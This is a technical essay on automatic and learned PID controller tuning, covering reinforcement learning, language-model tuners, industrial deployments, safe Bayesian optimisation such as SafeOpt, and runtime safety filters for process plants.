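A gate that checks only the size and timing of a change cannot predict whether the new setting will produce a good result. The safety layer in *Agent-authored deposition recipes for X-ray multilayer mirrors* (2026) has the same weakness. In that work, a language-model agent operates a machine for coating mirrors, under the same interlocks as human operators. The safety layer can block forbidden actions, but it cannot predict a bad coating because it has no model of the coating process. The researchers therefore judge the finished mirror separately.

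On the heater, all five changes from 1.20 to 1.74 pass the gate. If the worst-case heater's time constant has halved in the meantime, the gain margin ends up at only the 1.15 calculated earlier, and the gate has just delayed that result. Separate gates can miss a similar problem on interacting loops such as the grinding mill's. A runtime filter that predicts the effect of each proposal could catch some of these cases if its plant model is accurate enough.

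The same limits can also block a correction. Suppose Kc is 1.74 when the process gain and dead time both double, leaving a margin of 1.13. Restoring a margin of 2 would require lowering Kc to about 0.98. The tuner would take an hour and a half of small steps to reach 1.31, where the 24-hour limit would stop it with a margin of 1.5. The next day it could lower Kc only to 1.11, the bottom of the permitted range.

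Returning immediately to the fallback gain of 1.20 would raise the margin to 1.64, so the gate should exempt that move from its step, waiting and cumulative limits. It shouldn't exempt every reduction in gain, because a reactor that can run away needs a minimum gain to stay stable. That margin of 1.64 is still below the 2 that the engineers wanted, because they verified the fallback gain on a heater with a shorter dead time and a lower process gain.

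## How do learned tuners choose settings, and what have they achieved?

Automatic tuning is older than learned tuners. In 1984 two Swedish control engineers, Karl Åström and Tore Hägglund, described relay auto-tuning, which suppliers later built into commercial controllers. On the water heater, a relay tuner would take over the steam valve and switch it between two positions, 5 points above normal and 5 points below, each time the temperature crossed the setpoint. Because of the dead time, every correction arrives late, so the temperature settles into a steady swing of about 0.9 °C either side of the setpoint, with a period of about 73 seconds. From the size of the swing, a, and the size of the valve movement, d, the tuner estimates the gain at which a purely proportional controller would keep the heater cycling forever:

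Ku ≈ 4d / (πa)

For the heater, this gives a Ku of 7.0. The exact value from the heater's model is 8.5; the estimate is low because the formula treats the valve's square wave as a smooth one. A Ziegler-Nichols rule then sets Kc to 0.45 times the estimated Ku, which is 3.2, and Ti to the period divided by 1.2, which is 61 seconds.

These settings are stable on the heater as tested, but if the process gain later rose to 1.5 and the dead time to 30 seconds, the loop would be slightly unstable. A relay test measures the plant on the day of the test, so it can't supply a worst-case limit like the 1.74 calculated earlier. The test is predictable, since the valve never moves more than 5 points and the same swing always leads to the same gains. It is also quick, at about ten minutes for commercial auto-tuners such as Honeywell's, according to *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Shallow Controllers*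 (Lawrence, Forbes and colleagues, 2021).

### Tuning as reinforcement learning

A reinforcement-learning tuner tries settings, scores the results, and shifts towards the settings that scored well, rather than using a formula to turn a measurement into gains. Engineers have to define four things before it can start.

The state is the information the tuner has when it makes a decision. On the heater, this could be the last few minutes of temperature errors and valve positions, along with the water flow and the current gains. A single reading isn't enough because the heater has a dead time of 20 seconds, so the current temperature depends on where the valve was 20 seconds ago.

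The action is the change to the controller. It can be a complete new setting, such as Kc = 1.32, or an increment, such as +0.12. Increments are easier to use with a gate that limits the size of each step, but the state must then include the current gains, because adding 0.12 has a different effect at a gain of 1.20 than at 1.70.

The reward is a score, usually negative, that the tuner tries to make as large as possible. A common choice subtracts the size of the error and a penalty for moving the valve:

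r = −|e| − 0.1·(Δu)²

When the error is 2 °C, a 1-point valve movement gives a reward of −2.1 and a 5-point movement gives −4.5.

An episode is one complete trial. For the heater it might be a setpoint change from 60 to 62 °C and the ten minutes that follow. The tuner looks for the policy, meaning the rule from states to actions, with the highest expected total:

J = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

The discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less. At a typical value of 0.99 and one step a second, an error 100 seconds from now counts for 37 per cent of the same error today. (Bayesian optimisation also learns from trials, but fits a statistical model of how the score depends on the gains.)

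A tuner can only learn what its reward measures, and few rewards measure a stability margin. On the heater in its original condition, with Ti at 100 seconds, a gain of 3.1 accumulates about 3 per cent less total error after a setpoint change than a gain of 2.5, so a tuner scored only on error would choose the higher gain. But in the worst case the engineers planned for, the higher gain has a stability margin of only 1.13, compared with 1.40 for the lower one.

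### A PID controller as the policy

In most recent work the policy is a neural network, which can have thousands of adjustable numbers. Lawrence and colleagues instead used a PID controller as the policy. Its output is a weighted sum of a few signals, so they treated it as a small network with four weights: the three gains and a term that limits windup. Training adjusts these weights directly and produces an ordinary tuned PID controller that an engineer can read and a standard industrial controller can run.

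A second, larger network, called the critic, learns from recorded data to predict the total future reward of a control move. Suppose the critic predicts that opening the valve slightly further would have raised the reward at moments when the error was growing. The proportional term responds to a growing error, so the program raises the proportional gain. In symbols, with Q for the critic's prediction, Δe for the change in error and α for a small step size, the update is:

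Kp ← Kp + α · average of (Δe · ∂Q/∂u)

The other gains have similar updates. People call this approach "model-free" because nobody writes down equations for the process. But Lawrence and colleagues point out that the critic captures the process dynamics indirectly, so it is a kind of plant model, fitted to the conditions the training data covered.

The method was tested on a rig at a Honeywell laboratory in Vancouver. A pump lifts water from a lower tank to an upper one, and the water drains back through a pipe. One PID controller reads the upper tank's level and sets a target flow, and a second adjusts the pump to deliver that flow. The program tuned only the level controller, without any prior training in simulation.

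Each episode lasted about four minutes and consisted of a change in the level setpoint, for example from 60 to 65 cm. The control software stored gains known to be stable and could switch to them whenever the learned gains tracked the setpoint too poorly. These fallback gains brought the tank back to rest before the next episode, so the experiment could run unsupervised.

One run started with gains that overshot by about 40 per cent, and another with gains that took about three and a half minutes to settle. In both, performance levelled off after about ten episodes, or 40 minutes. The researchers then compared the gains from three training runs with those from the SIMC rule and from Honeywell's relay tuner:

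| Source of the gains | Total error (scaled) | Overshoot | Settling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning, average of three runs | 39.3 | 6.4% | 127 s |
| SIMC | 47.7 | 7.8% | 215 s |
| Relay tuner | 54.1 | 9.1% | 160 s |

The comparison somewhat favours the learned gains, because training minimised almost the same total error that the researchers used as a score, while the other two methods have different aims. The SIMC row also shows only one of the five speed settings they tried. Two slower settings overshot less but had more total error.

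The less prominent results in the appendix are more informative about safety. The researchers half closed the tank's outlet valve, then reopened it and halved the gain of the pump's flow controller, without retraining the level controller either time. Two runs trained on the reward above overshot by an average of 11.0 and 7.5 per cent across the normal rig and both altered versions, compared with 13.3 per cent for the SIMC gains. Two other runs, whose reward used the squared error, averaged 22.9 and 48.2 per cent.

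The training data mattered about as much. One run used only large setpoint changes, which drove the pump to its limit every time, and its gains overshot by 37.8 per cent on average. Another run with the same reward and starting gains used a mix of large and small changes, and its gains overshot by 11.1 per cent. These results all come from single training runs on one rig, so chance may explain part of the differences. They still suggest that the reward and the choice of practice runs can greatly change the safety margin, even with the same algorithm and tank.

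### New gains every few seconds

In *Control-Informed Reinforcement Learning for Chemical Processes*, Bloor, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) designed a tuner that keeps adjusting the gains, whereas the two-tank tuner stops once it has found good ones. At every time step, a small neural network takes the last three measurements and setpoints and outputs new PID gains, which a PID controller uses to calculate the next change in its output. The network therefore works like a gain schedule with a continuous range of entries.

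The researchers simulated a stirred reactor in which substance A turns into the product, B, which then turns into an unwanted substance, C. One loop controls the concentration of B by adjusting the temperature of the cooling jacket, and the other controls the volume by adjusting the feed. Each 25-minute run has 120 steps, so the gains can change every 12.5 seconds. The heater's gate, with its 30-minute wait, would allow one change per run. A design like this has to rely on the range of each gain instead, and the researchers clamped every gain to a fixed range.

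They trained the network by trial and selection. The program generated 30 random networks, kept the best, and had a group of 15 candidates search around it for 150 rounds. This took about ten minutes on a laptop. Training used nine setpoints for B between 0.1 and 0.8 mol per cubic metre. The test then moved from 0.075, just outside that range, to 0.45 and 0.75. Scores closer to zero are better:

| Controller | Test within or near the trained range | Test up to 0.88 |
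|---|---|---|
| Network that sets PID gains | −1.33 | −4.04 |
| Fixed PID gains | −1.77 | −6.81 |
| Network that moves the actuators directly | −2.08 | not tested |
| Network that sets PID gains, retrained on a wider range | not tested | −2.07 |

Bloor and colleagues call the advantage over fixed gains in the first test marginal, and say it might come from badly chosen fixed gains. The advantage over the network without a PID controller is larger. In a separate test with an unmeasured change in the feed, the scores were −1.38 with the PID controller and −1.76 without it, probably because a PID controller uses feedback from the error to respond to a disturbance even if it wasn't included in training.

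In the second test, both the fixed controller and the learned tuner became unstable. Heating the jacket normally produces more B, but above a jacket temperature of about 390 K, the second reaction consumes B fast enough that more heat reduces the amount of B. A controller with a large positive gain then responds to a shortage of B by making the shortage worse. The permitted range for the proportional gain, −5 to 25, included the small or negative values that this condition needs. The range also allowed large positive gains, and the network kept the gain large and positive because it had never trained under this condition. Training on setpoints up to the maximum prevented the instability in simulation, but this helps only if the engineers know beforehand that the process behaves differently at high temperature.

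### A language model as the tuning engineer

Language models can also choose gains. A plant engineer often retunes a loop by looking at its response, deciding what is wrong, changing the gains and looking again. In *A Physics-Informed Framework for PID Tuning of Chemical Processes*, Shou, Hong and colleagues at Zhejiang University (2026) used language models to automate this routine and tested the method on 200 simulated processes. Half had the same three-number model as the water heater, and the other half had a second lag. Dead times ranged from 1 to 200 seconds.

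The researchers started every case with deliberately poor gains, for example by making the integral term too strong. The language model received the current gains, the dead time, eight measurements of the response (such as overshoot and settling time), a short written diagnosis, and ten worked examples, but not the equations of the process. It returned three gains, and a simulator used them to calculate the response to a setpoint change.

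The program accepted the gains if the response settled within 5 per cent of the setpoint, overshot by less than 15 per cent and ended with an error below 1 per cent. Otherwise it sent the new measurements back to the model, which had up to eight tries.

| Model | Accepted on the first try | Accepted within eight tries |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 56.5% | 77% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 71.0% | 83% |
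| Qwen3-0.6B, untrained | 15.5% | 15.5% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, after learning from examples | 86.5% | 95% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, after reinforcement learning as well | 94.0% | 95% |

The first two are large models that run on their suppliers' computers. Their final success rates ranged from 75 to 89 per cent across process types. The third has only 0.6 billion parameters and can run on a single graphics processor at the plant. Without training, it was useless as a tuner. Whenever its first answer failed, it repeated the same gains in all the remaining rounds, and 25 of its 31 successes used gains copied from the worked examples.

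Training made the small model better than both large ones. It first learned from 40,000 examples. In each, a standard formula had calculated the final gains from the process model, and a simulation had confirmed them. Reinforcement learning then raised the model's first-try success from 86.5 to 94.0 per cent. Success rose from 79 to 96 per cent on the harder processes with two lags, but fell slightly on the simpler ones, from 94 to 92 per cent.

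The reward for this second stage has three separate bands:

| Result of the proposed gains in simulation | Reward |
|---|---|
| Unreadable reply, gains with the wrong sign, runaway response or failed stability check | −1 |
| Stable, but not accepted | −0.5 to 0 |
| Stable and accepted | 0.5 to 1 |

Within the two upper bands, a quality score Q between −1 and 1 determines the exact reward. Q combines the stability margin, the shape of the response, the reduction in total error, the size of the gains and the format of the reply. For accepted gains, the reward is ½ + (Q + 1)/4. An unstable loop gets −1 however fast it is, and any stable loop gets at least −0.5, whereas in an ordinary weighted sum a very fast response could make up for a poor stability score.

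The stability check has two parts. The first, the Routh–Hurwitz test, uses the coefficients of a polynomial to determine whether swings die out. It can't handle a dead time directly, so the researchers used an approximation. The second part calculates the phase margin with the exact dead time and fails any gains that make the margin zero or negative. Both parts use the true equations of the simulated process. The small model isn't given those equations, but its training depends on them completely. On a real plant, the same check would be only as good as the engineers' plant model.

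Passing the acceptance test does not show that a gain is within the worst-case limit. On the water heater, a gain of 3.1 would overshoot by about 13 per cent and pass, although the worst-case limit is 1.74. The test checks only one setpoint change on one version of the process, while a gain limit has to cover every version the plant may turn into.

Too much training also made the small model worse. It solved 109 of 200 validation cases in a compressed form used during training after 100 steps of reinforcement learning, but only 38 after 800 steps. Shou and colleagues kept the version from step 100, which they could identify only because they had set aside validation cases. A company that let such a model keep learning on its control loops would need a similar fixed test, or it might not notice the decline.

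The stability-first reward made the tuned loops slower. The final model had a larger total error than the version trained only on examples in 125 of the 200 cases, mostly because it chose less integral action, and a smaller error in the other 75. Less integral action reduces overshoot after a setpoint change, but on a loop whose main job is to reject disturbances, it could leave the process outside its operating envelope for longer. The benchmark contains no disturbances that would show this.

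The large models also had weaknesses. On the simpler processes, DeepSeek's success rate was 89 per cent with only three headline measurements but 75 per cent with the verbal diagnosis, which the researchers had expected to help. On the harder processes, removing the diagnosis cut its success rate from 79 to 62 per cent. When the researchers replaced the worked examples with more aggressive ones, DeepSeek proposed gains that produced 46 per cent overshoot in one case, and the acceptance test rejected them. The examples in a prompt are therefore also a tuning setting, and a plant should control who can edit them.

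In the four cases the researchers show in detail, the standard formula that supplied the training targets produced a lower total error than any of the language models' gains that passed the acceptance test. The comparison is unequal because the formula used the process model. But a plant with a good process model can use the formula directly, so language models are mainly of interest for plants without one.

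The benchmark by Shou and colleagues ran entirely in simulation, without valve limits or measurement noise, and they say it doesn't establish readiness for a plant. They also cite an experiment in which a language model supervised the PID controller of a water tank. The model improved the response in normal conditions but changed the gains erratically when the sensor drifted.

### The distillation tower at Yokkaichi

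The evidence from working plants comes from learned systems that do something other than tune settings. At the ENEOS Materials plant in Yokkaichi, the learned controller moves two valves on a distillation tower. As described earlier, it ran for 35 days without a manual takeover in 2022, has been in use for more than four years since, and reportedly cut steam use by 40 per cent.

The companies chose the tower because conventional control had failed there. Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, a case study with interviews of plant staff, explains that changes in the weather and other outside influences had defeated both the ordinary control system and a more advanced one. Automation World's *Artificial Intelligence Autonomously Controls JSR Chemical Plant* dates the algorithm to 2018, when Yokogawa developed it with the Nara Institute of Science and Technology. (JSR owned the plant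 at the time of the test.)

The project began in August 2020 with a subsidy from the Japanese government. According to Control Global, engineers sent the controller back to the simulator for more training if they couldn't explain one of its actions or if the energy saving was unclear. Six months of operator review followed.

The fixed rules, alarms and interlocks were in place, and the operators could also switch the controller off at any time. Staff told Yokogawa that the controller keeps the level within 5 per cent of the target, and that they hope to reach 2 per cent.

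During the 35-day test, some operators phoned a manager to ask whether they could stop the controller, because it was moving the valves in ways they had never thought of. They got used to it, and staff now say they learn from it. Their acceptance is a slight safety concern, because a faulty controller would also make unfamiliar moves. The fallback of switching off the controller is also a problem, because conventional operation of the tower required frequent manual adjustment of these two valves, and after four years the operators may be out of practice.

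Yokogawa (2022) said that the test had confirmed that reinforcement learning "can be safely applied in an actual plant", but 35 days of operation can't support much of a safety claim. If failures happened at random, a controller that failed 31 times a year would still have a 5 per cent chance of running for 35 days without one. For four years without a failure, the same calculation gives about 0.75 failures a year, which is still more than seven times the 0.1 demands a year assumed for the reactor's interlock. The published results leave out how often the fixed rules overrode the controller, so readers can't tell how much of the good record was due to those rules. Yokogawa claims only that its controllers can handle unfamiliar situations "to a certain extent".

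### Fadhili and Google's data centres

Aramco's Fadhili plant uses the same algorithm on its acid-gas unit, which Engineer Live calls one of the most dynamic and energy-intensive parts of a gas plant. Yokogawa (2025) says the agents control the unit directly, which suggests they adjust valves or setpoints rather than the controllers' gains.

The engineers introduced the agents in three phases, one section of the unit at a time. Hydrocarbon Engineering's *Aramco and Yokogawa announce major AI milestone* reports that they trained the agents on a simulator, evaluated their reliability, and then connected them to the plant's existing control system so that its safety functions would still apply. Besides the 10 to 15 per cent savings in steam and amine, *Yokogawa Electric Deploys AI Solution at Aramco’s Fadhili Gas Plant* (Cook, 2025) reports that the plant uses about 5 per cent less electricity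 and that operators intervene less often. These reports all appeared within days after Yokogawa's announcement, so they don't confirm it independently. A detailed evaluation was still under way at the time.

Google DeepMind's control of data-centre cooling is an older example. The company first used neural networks to recommend settings to operators, then said in 2018 that its system was adjusting the cooling equipment directly. Every five minutes, the system predicted how different actions would affect energy use and chose the best one that met its safety constraints. The data centre's own control system checked the action against a separate set of limits before carrying it out, and operators could take back control. DeepMind reported average energy savings of about 30 per cent. Overheating servers is expensive, but less dangerous than a runaway reaction in a chemical plant.

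| Site | What the learned system moves | What stayed in force | Who reported the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yokkaichi | Two valves | Fixed rules, alarms, interlocks, off switch | ENEOS Materials and Yokogawa |
| Fadhili | Probably valves or setpoints | The plant's existing safety functions | Yokogawa and Aramco |
| Google data centres | Settings of cooling equipment | Local checks, operator override | Google DeepMind |

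### What carries over to gain tuning

All three deployments support keeping conventional protection in place and handing over control in stages. The six months of operator review at Yokkaichi would be harder to repeat for controller gains. An experienced operator can judge whether a proposed valve position of 46 per cent makes sense, but few could judge a change in Kc from 1.32 to 1.45, which has no visible effect while the process is steady. For the review to have any value, operators would need to see the predicted stability margin next to each proposal, or make a small setpoint change after accepting it.

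Gain tuning is easier in one respect than the job of the controller at Yokkaichi, which has to keep making decisions for as long as it runs the tower. Once a tuner like the one on the two-tank rig has found good gains, the plant can switch it off, have an engineer check the three numbers, and keep them.

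## Can a tuner learn on a running plant without crossing the limits?

To find good gains on a running plant, a tuner has to try some that nobody has tested there, and a few will be worse than the current ones. If a bad trial could push the process out of its operating envelope, the tuner needs a way to assess gains before trying them.

### Bayesian optimisation

Bayesian optimisation suits problems where each trial is slow or expensive. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (Stenger, Brunzema and colleagues, 2026) reviews 110 studies that used it on real hardware. The tuner runs the loop with one set of gains, scores the response, and fits a statistical model to all the scores so far. The model is nearly always a Gaussian process, which gives each untried set of gains a predicted score, μ, and a standard deviation, σ. It assumes that similar gains give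 similar results, so σ is small near past trials and grows with distance. A formula called the kernel sets how quickly the similarity between results fades as the gains move apart.

When a lower score is better, one simple rule is to try the gain with the lowest value of μ − βσ, where μ is the predicted score, σ is its standard deviation, and a larger β makes the tuner favor uncertain gains more. Suppose the model predicts a total error of 40 at a gain of 1.2, with a standard deviation of 1, and 42 at a gain of 1.5, with a standard deviation of 3. With β at 2, the values are 38 and 36, so the tuner tries 1.5. Its predicted error is higher, but the actual error could be much lower than predicted.

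A PID controller has only a few parameters to tune, so tens of trials may be enough. Deep reinforcement learning typically needs millions of interactions, according to Stenger and colleagues.

Ordinary Bayesian optimisation is unsuitable for a plant in production because it usually begins with random trials, and nothing stops it from trying a gain that overshoots badly. Constrained Bayesian optimisation adds a second model, for example of overshoot, and requires the final gains to stay within a limit, but trials during the search may cross it. Safe Bayesian optimisation requires every trial to stay within the limit.

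### SafeOpt, step by step

The best-known safe method is SafeOpt, which Sui and colleagues published in 2015. The original uses a single measurement as both the score and the safety check, and later versions model them separately. With an overshoot limit of 15 per cent, it works like this:

1. Start from a gain that engineers already know to be safe.
2. After each trial, update the Gaussian process for overshoot and calculate an upper bound, μ + βσ, and a lower bound, μ − βσ, at every gain.
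3. Add a new gain k′ to the safe set if some gain k already in the set satisfies u(k) + L·|k′ − k| ≤ 15. Here u is the upper bound and L is the steepest slope that the overshoot curve can have.
4. Within the safe set, find the gains that could still be the best, and the gains near the edge whose trial might enlarge the set.
5. Try whichever of those gains has the widest bounds, then go back to step 2.

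Suppose a loop overshoots by 5 per cent at a gain of 1.0, and engineers assume that overshoot rises by at most 20 percentage points per unit of gain. Ignoring measurement noise, the 10 points of room allow an increase of 10/20 = 0.5, so gains up to 1.5 count as safe. If the true slope is 12, the search creeps towards the limit:

| Trial | Gain | Overshoot | Highest gain now judged safe |
|---|---|---|---|
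| 1 | 1.0 | 5% | 1.50 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 11% | 1.70 |
| 3 | 1.7 | 13.4% | 1.78 |
| 4 | 1.78 | 14.4% | 1.81 |

The overshoot actually reaches 15 per cent at a gain of 1.83, and the search never passes it.

If the true slope is 40, the second trial overshoots by 25 per cent, and the tuner detects that the assumed slope was wrong only by crossing the limit. If the engineers had assumed a slope of 40, the second trial would have stopped at 1.25 and overshot by exactly 15 per cent. Noise also shrinks the safe set. With the original assumed slope, if the bounds on the first measurement were 3 and 7 per cent, gains would count as safe only up to 1.4.

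### What the guarantee assumes

SafeOpt's guarantee is that, with a probability of at least 1 − δ, no trial in the whole search crosses the limit. The engineers choose δ. At 1 per cent, a site that tuned 300 loops this way should expect up to three searches to cross a limit, even with every assumption satisfied. The assumptions are:

- The starting gains are safe.
- The overshoot curve is never steeper than L.
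- The curve belongs to the family of functions associated with the kernel, and its norm is no larger than a known number, B. The norm measures how large and how jagged a curve is. (Mathematicians call the family a reproducing kernel Hilbert space.)
- Large measurement errors are no more common than under a normal distribution of known width, R.
- The curve stays the same from one trial to the next.

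The last assumption fails if, for example, the water flow through a heater changes between trials. B and R determine how wide the bounds must be. One valid formula is:

β = B + (R/√λ)·√(2 ln(det(I + K/λ)/δ))

K is the matrix of kernel similarities between the gains tried so far, I is the identity matrix, and λ is the noise variance the engineers set for the Gaussian process.

### Bounds that the theorem doesn't cover

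*On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Fiedler, Menn et al., 2024) found that practical versions of SafeOpt don't calculate β this way. Older formulas often give bounds so wide that the tuner can't explore at all, so programmers fix β at 2, 3 or 4, and the guarantee no longer applies.

To see whether this matters, the researchers generated a random function and ran SafeOpt on it 10,000 times with β at 2. In 2,862 runs (29 per cent), at least one trial was unsafe. The function came from the family SafeOpt assumes, and the slope bound was 10 per cent above the function's true maximum slope, so the failures came from the fixed β. The failure rate may be very different for other functions. In a separate test of 100 random functions, the true curve left the bounds in an average of 27 per cent of data sets, with a standard deviation larger than that average.

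The first of two proposed repairs, Real-β-SafeOpt, calculates β from newer, tighter formulas such as the one above, which restores the guarantee if B is right. But according to *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025), nobody knows how to work out B from ordinary engineering knowledge, and a value that is too low leads to significant safety violations. An engineer may have some idea of how fast overshoot rises with gain, but probably doesn't know the curve's norm.

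The other repair, Lipschitz-only safe Bayesian optimisation (LoSBO), leaves B out of the safety check. A new gain is safe if:

measured overshoot + E + L·|k′ − k| ≤ 15

E is the largest possible measurement error. The Gaussian process only chooses among gains that have passed this check, so a poor statistical model wastes trials but can't make them unsafe. Fiedler and colleagues found that LoSBO also outperformed existing methods on several kinds of function.

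LoSBO still needs L, and the tuner can't safely measure it, because its trials have to be safe and may miss the steepest part of the curve. For example, in its original condition, with Ti at 100 seconds, the water heater doesn't overshoot after a setpoint change at any gain up to about 1.84. Trials over the whole permitted range, 1.11 to 1.74, would therefore suggest a slope of zero. At higher gains the slope reaches about 20 points per unit of gain, and in the worst case the engineers planned for, with a process gain of 1.5 and a dead time of 30 seconds, it reaches 45.

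Stenger and colleagues suggest estimating L from a sensitivity analysis or a simulation. This is reasonable, but it makes the safety of the search depend on the plant model again.

### Tuning a proton accelerator

The High Intensity Proton Accelerator at the Paul Scherrer Institute in Switzerland is a demanding test for a tuner because its interlocks stop the beam when too many protons stray into the equipment. *Tuning Particle Accelerators with Safety Constraints using Bayesian Optimization* (Kirschner, Mutný and colleagues, 2022) describes a tuner that adjusted the strength of magnets that shape the beam. Its score was a weighted sum of about 60 beam-loss readings, and it had to keep 224 signals below their limits. Where a signal had a warning level below its interlock level, the tuner used the warning level as the limit.

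SafeOpt checks a grid of settings, which is impossible with 16 magnets because even ten values for each would give 10¹⁶ combinations. The researchers' method first tries settings close to the best one found so far, then searches along the line on which the model predicts the fastest improvement. The main version limits each step to 10 per cent of a normalised range. It treats an untried setting as unsafe until there is evidence that it is safe, and normally stays 10 per cent below each limit.

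The researchers compared it with two common search methods, Nelder–Mead and CMA-ES, and with Bayesian optimisation that ignored the limits:

| Test | Method | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Low beam current, 5 magnets | Nelder–Mead | Crossed limits at steps 2 to 4, interlock at step 12 |
| | Bayesian, ignoring limits | Interlock at step 19 |
| | CMA-ES | Crossed a limit at step 12, no interlock |
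| | Safe Bayesian versions | No interlocks |
| Full beam current, 16 magnets | CMA-ES | Interlock, run ended after 50 steps |
| | Safe Bayesian, one magnet at a time | Interlock, run ended after 110 steps |
| | Safe Bayesian, along the predicted best direction | Two runs, no interlocks |

A method designed to be safe therefore caused an interlock at full beam current. Both safe versions in that test used an earlier setup that merged the 224 limits into one and kept no margin below it. The researchers suspect that the merged signal was too jagged for the Gaussian process, or that noise pushed a reading over its limit. The two clean runs are encouraging but prove little, because a method that caused an interlock in three runs out of four would still have a 6 per cent chance of two clean runs in a row.

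Optimisation took about 1.5 times as long without a limit on step size, because the accelerator's own feedback systems needed longer to settle after each large change. On the institute's X-ray laser, the version with limited steps reached a similar final result to the other versions and kept the output steadier during the search.

The interlocks also stopped the beam before the system recorded the reading, so there is no record of how far those trials went over the limit. On a chemical reactor, a trip would leave the same gap in the tuner's data and add to the interlock's demand rate.

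Kirschner and colleagues warn that safety depends on the modelling assumptions. They plot the predicted safe set during the search so an operator can check whether it looks plausible. Plotting it is easy when the search covers one magnet or one line at a time, and would also work for a single gain on a heater.

### Commissioning an industrial drive

Operators can also run the tuner when bad trials do no harm. In *Towards Autonomous Commissioning of Industrial Drives via Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization*, Petrovic, Susto and Cenedese (2026) tuned an industrial motor drive before it was put to work. The drive has three cascaded control loops, for position, speed and current. The tuner set only the proportional and integral gains of the current loop, the fastest of the three.

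In each trial, the tuner wrote two whole numbers between 500 and 10,000 to the drive, applied a 40-millisecond pulse of current and scored the response on tracking error, late error, overshoot and oscillation. A run of 15 trials took about a minute and a half, and 100 trials took about 12 minutes. The preferred method was a tree-structured Parzen estimator, which models where good settings tend to lie instead of fitting a smooth curve to the scores. These are the results after 30 trials, averaged over five runs:

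| Source of the gains | Tracking error (scaled) | Overshoot |
|---|---|---|
| Experienced technicians | 0.00967 | 2.1% |
| Tree-structured Parzen estimator | 0.00676 | 4.5% |
| Gaussian process | 0.00690 | 4.3% |
| Random search | 0.00676 | 7.1% |

All three automatic methods reduced the tracking error by about 30 per cent, but at least doubled the overshoot. Random search did as well as the preferred method on tracking error, so after 30 trials the main benefit of the statistical models was less overshoot than with random search.

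The search had no overshoot limit, and the first ten trials of each run were random within the permitted range. An engineer can set a maximum overshoot for the final choice, but the program ignores that limit if no trial complies, and the published results didn't use one. The tests were safe because the motor had no load, the pulse was well below the rated peak current, and the researchers used the component of the current that produces no torque.

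Petrovic and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one motor and that the method still needs testing under load. The method would be hard to use on a heater in production, where each trial changes the temperature of product intended for sale. Heater trials are also much slower. At ten minutes each, 30 trials would take five hours, and the 30-minute wait in the heater's gate would increase that to 15 hours. The plant would have to stay the same throughout.

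### Stopping a trial that goes wrong

Reinforcement learning has no built-in equivalent of the safe set. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) lists no intrinsic guarantees for model-free reinforcement learning. For Bayesian tuning, it lists safe tuning under constraints and the properties that come with the controller's structure. A PID structure alone doesn't guarantee stability.

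Another option is to let the tuner try a doubtful gain and intervene if the response goes badly. In *Stability-Preserving Automatic Tuning of PID Control with Reinforcement Learning*, a supervisor switches to a baseline controller when a test's accumulated squared error exceeds the total from the baseline's own setpoint test. The tuner receives the poor final score, which makes it less likely to try similar gains again.

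On a simulated process with a 10-second dead time, some tests without the supervisor scored as low as −40 during training. With it, none scored below −20, and every response settled. The published plots show every "implemented" set of gains inside the stable region, but this is partly because of how "implemented" is defined. When the supervisor intervened, the plots show the baseline gains, although the process had run on the unstable ones until then.

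The threshold isn't an operating limit either, because it applies to accumulated error. A short, high peak can pass unnoticed if the rest of the response is good. Training took about 2,000 tests of 200 seconds each, or more than four and a half days of continuous setpoint changes on a real plant.

The method also relies on the baseline staying stable. In a further simulation, the process gain rose slowly from 0.3 to 0.5. The tuner's performance fell and then recovered as it learned new gains, while the fixed baseline's performance fell and did not recover. Based on the published model and ignoring the effect of sampling, the baseline has a gain margin of about 1.26 at the original process gain, so it can tolerate an increase of about 26 per cent. The simulated increase was 67 per cent, which would have made the baseline unstable by the end. A supervisor that switched to it then from a bad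 set of gains would not have stabilised the loop.

In their simulations of robot joints, Mishra and colleagues use a detector that stops a trial early if the response starts to diverge. This saves computing time and keeps extreme values out of the data. On a real plant, the process keeps running after a trial ends, so the program also has to restore gains that will bring the process back under control.

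The tuner then needs a score for the unfinished trial. A fixed penalty is simple, but it creates an abrupt jump in the scores that a Gaussian process models poorly. Stenger and colleagues describe an alternative that uses a pessimistic value from the model's predictions. With either method, the tuner learns to avoid the area only after a trial has failed there.

### Does learning in simulation avoid the problem?

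A tuner can do all its learning on a simulated heater, where overshoot harms nothing, and give the plant only the final gains. The drawback is that those gains aren't tested on the real plant until learning is over. A gain of 3.1 overshoots by 13 per cent on the water heater in its original condition, which is within the 15 per cent limit, but it would overshoot by about 90 per cent in the engineers' worst case. If the simulator included that case, the tuner would have to keep the gain below about 1.4 to meet the limit.

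Training on many versions of the plant is therefore much safer than training on one, as long as the score gives enough weight to the versions where the tuning performs badly. Mishra and colleagues varied the joint's time constant, gain, delay and measurement noise. Their tuning reduced the median tracking error from 0.687 to 0.470 and kept the median overshoot below 2 per cent. But they scored each set of gains by its median result across the simulated joints, so gains that failed on 40 per cent of the joints could still score well. Scoring by the worst result would be better for a safety limit.

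Simulations of some equipment aren't accurate enough to supply the final settings. Kirschner and colleagues say this is typical of accelerators, so operators tune them on the machine itself. A simulation can still provide two things a safe search needs before its first trial: a cautious starting gain and an estimate of the steepest slope. If the slope was estimated only for the heater's original condition, a search on the changed heater could cross the overshoot limit on its first step away from the starting gain.

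## Can a runtime filter correct a learned tuner's choice?

A runtime filter is software that checks a proposed setting or action against a safety condition at the moment of use and replaces it if the condition fails. A safe search relies instead on assumptions that engineers make before the first trial. A runtime filter also differs from the bounded-change gate, which compares each request with fixed limits, because it usually predicts how the plant will respond.

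Engineers could put a filter between the water heater's tuner and its controller to check each new gain before use. They could also put one between the controller and the steam valve to check every valve movement, whichever gain produced it.

### Checking the gains

Suppose the tuner outputs a Kc of 1.74. The filter puts this value into the plant model, calculates the gain margin, and simulates a slug of cold feed. It rejects the value if the margin is below 2 or the temperature leaves its permitted range. Since the gate allows one change every 30 minutes, the filter has time to simulate hundreds of versions of the heater. It also tests the whole loop, so it would catch a shortened integral time that a check on Kc alone would accept.

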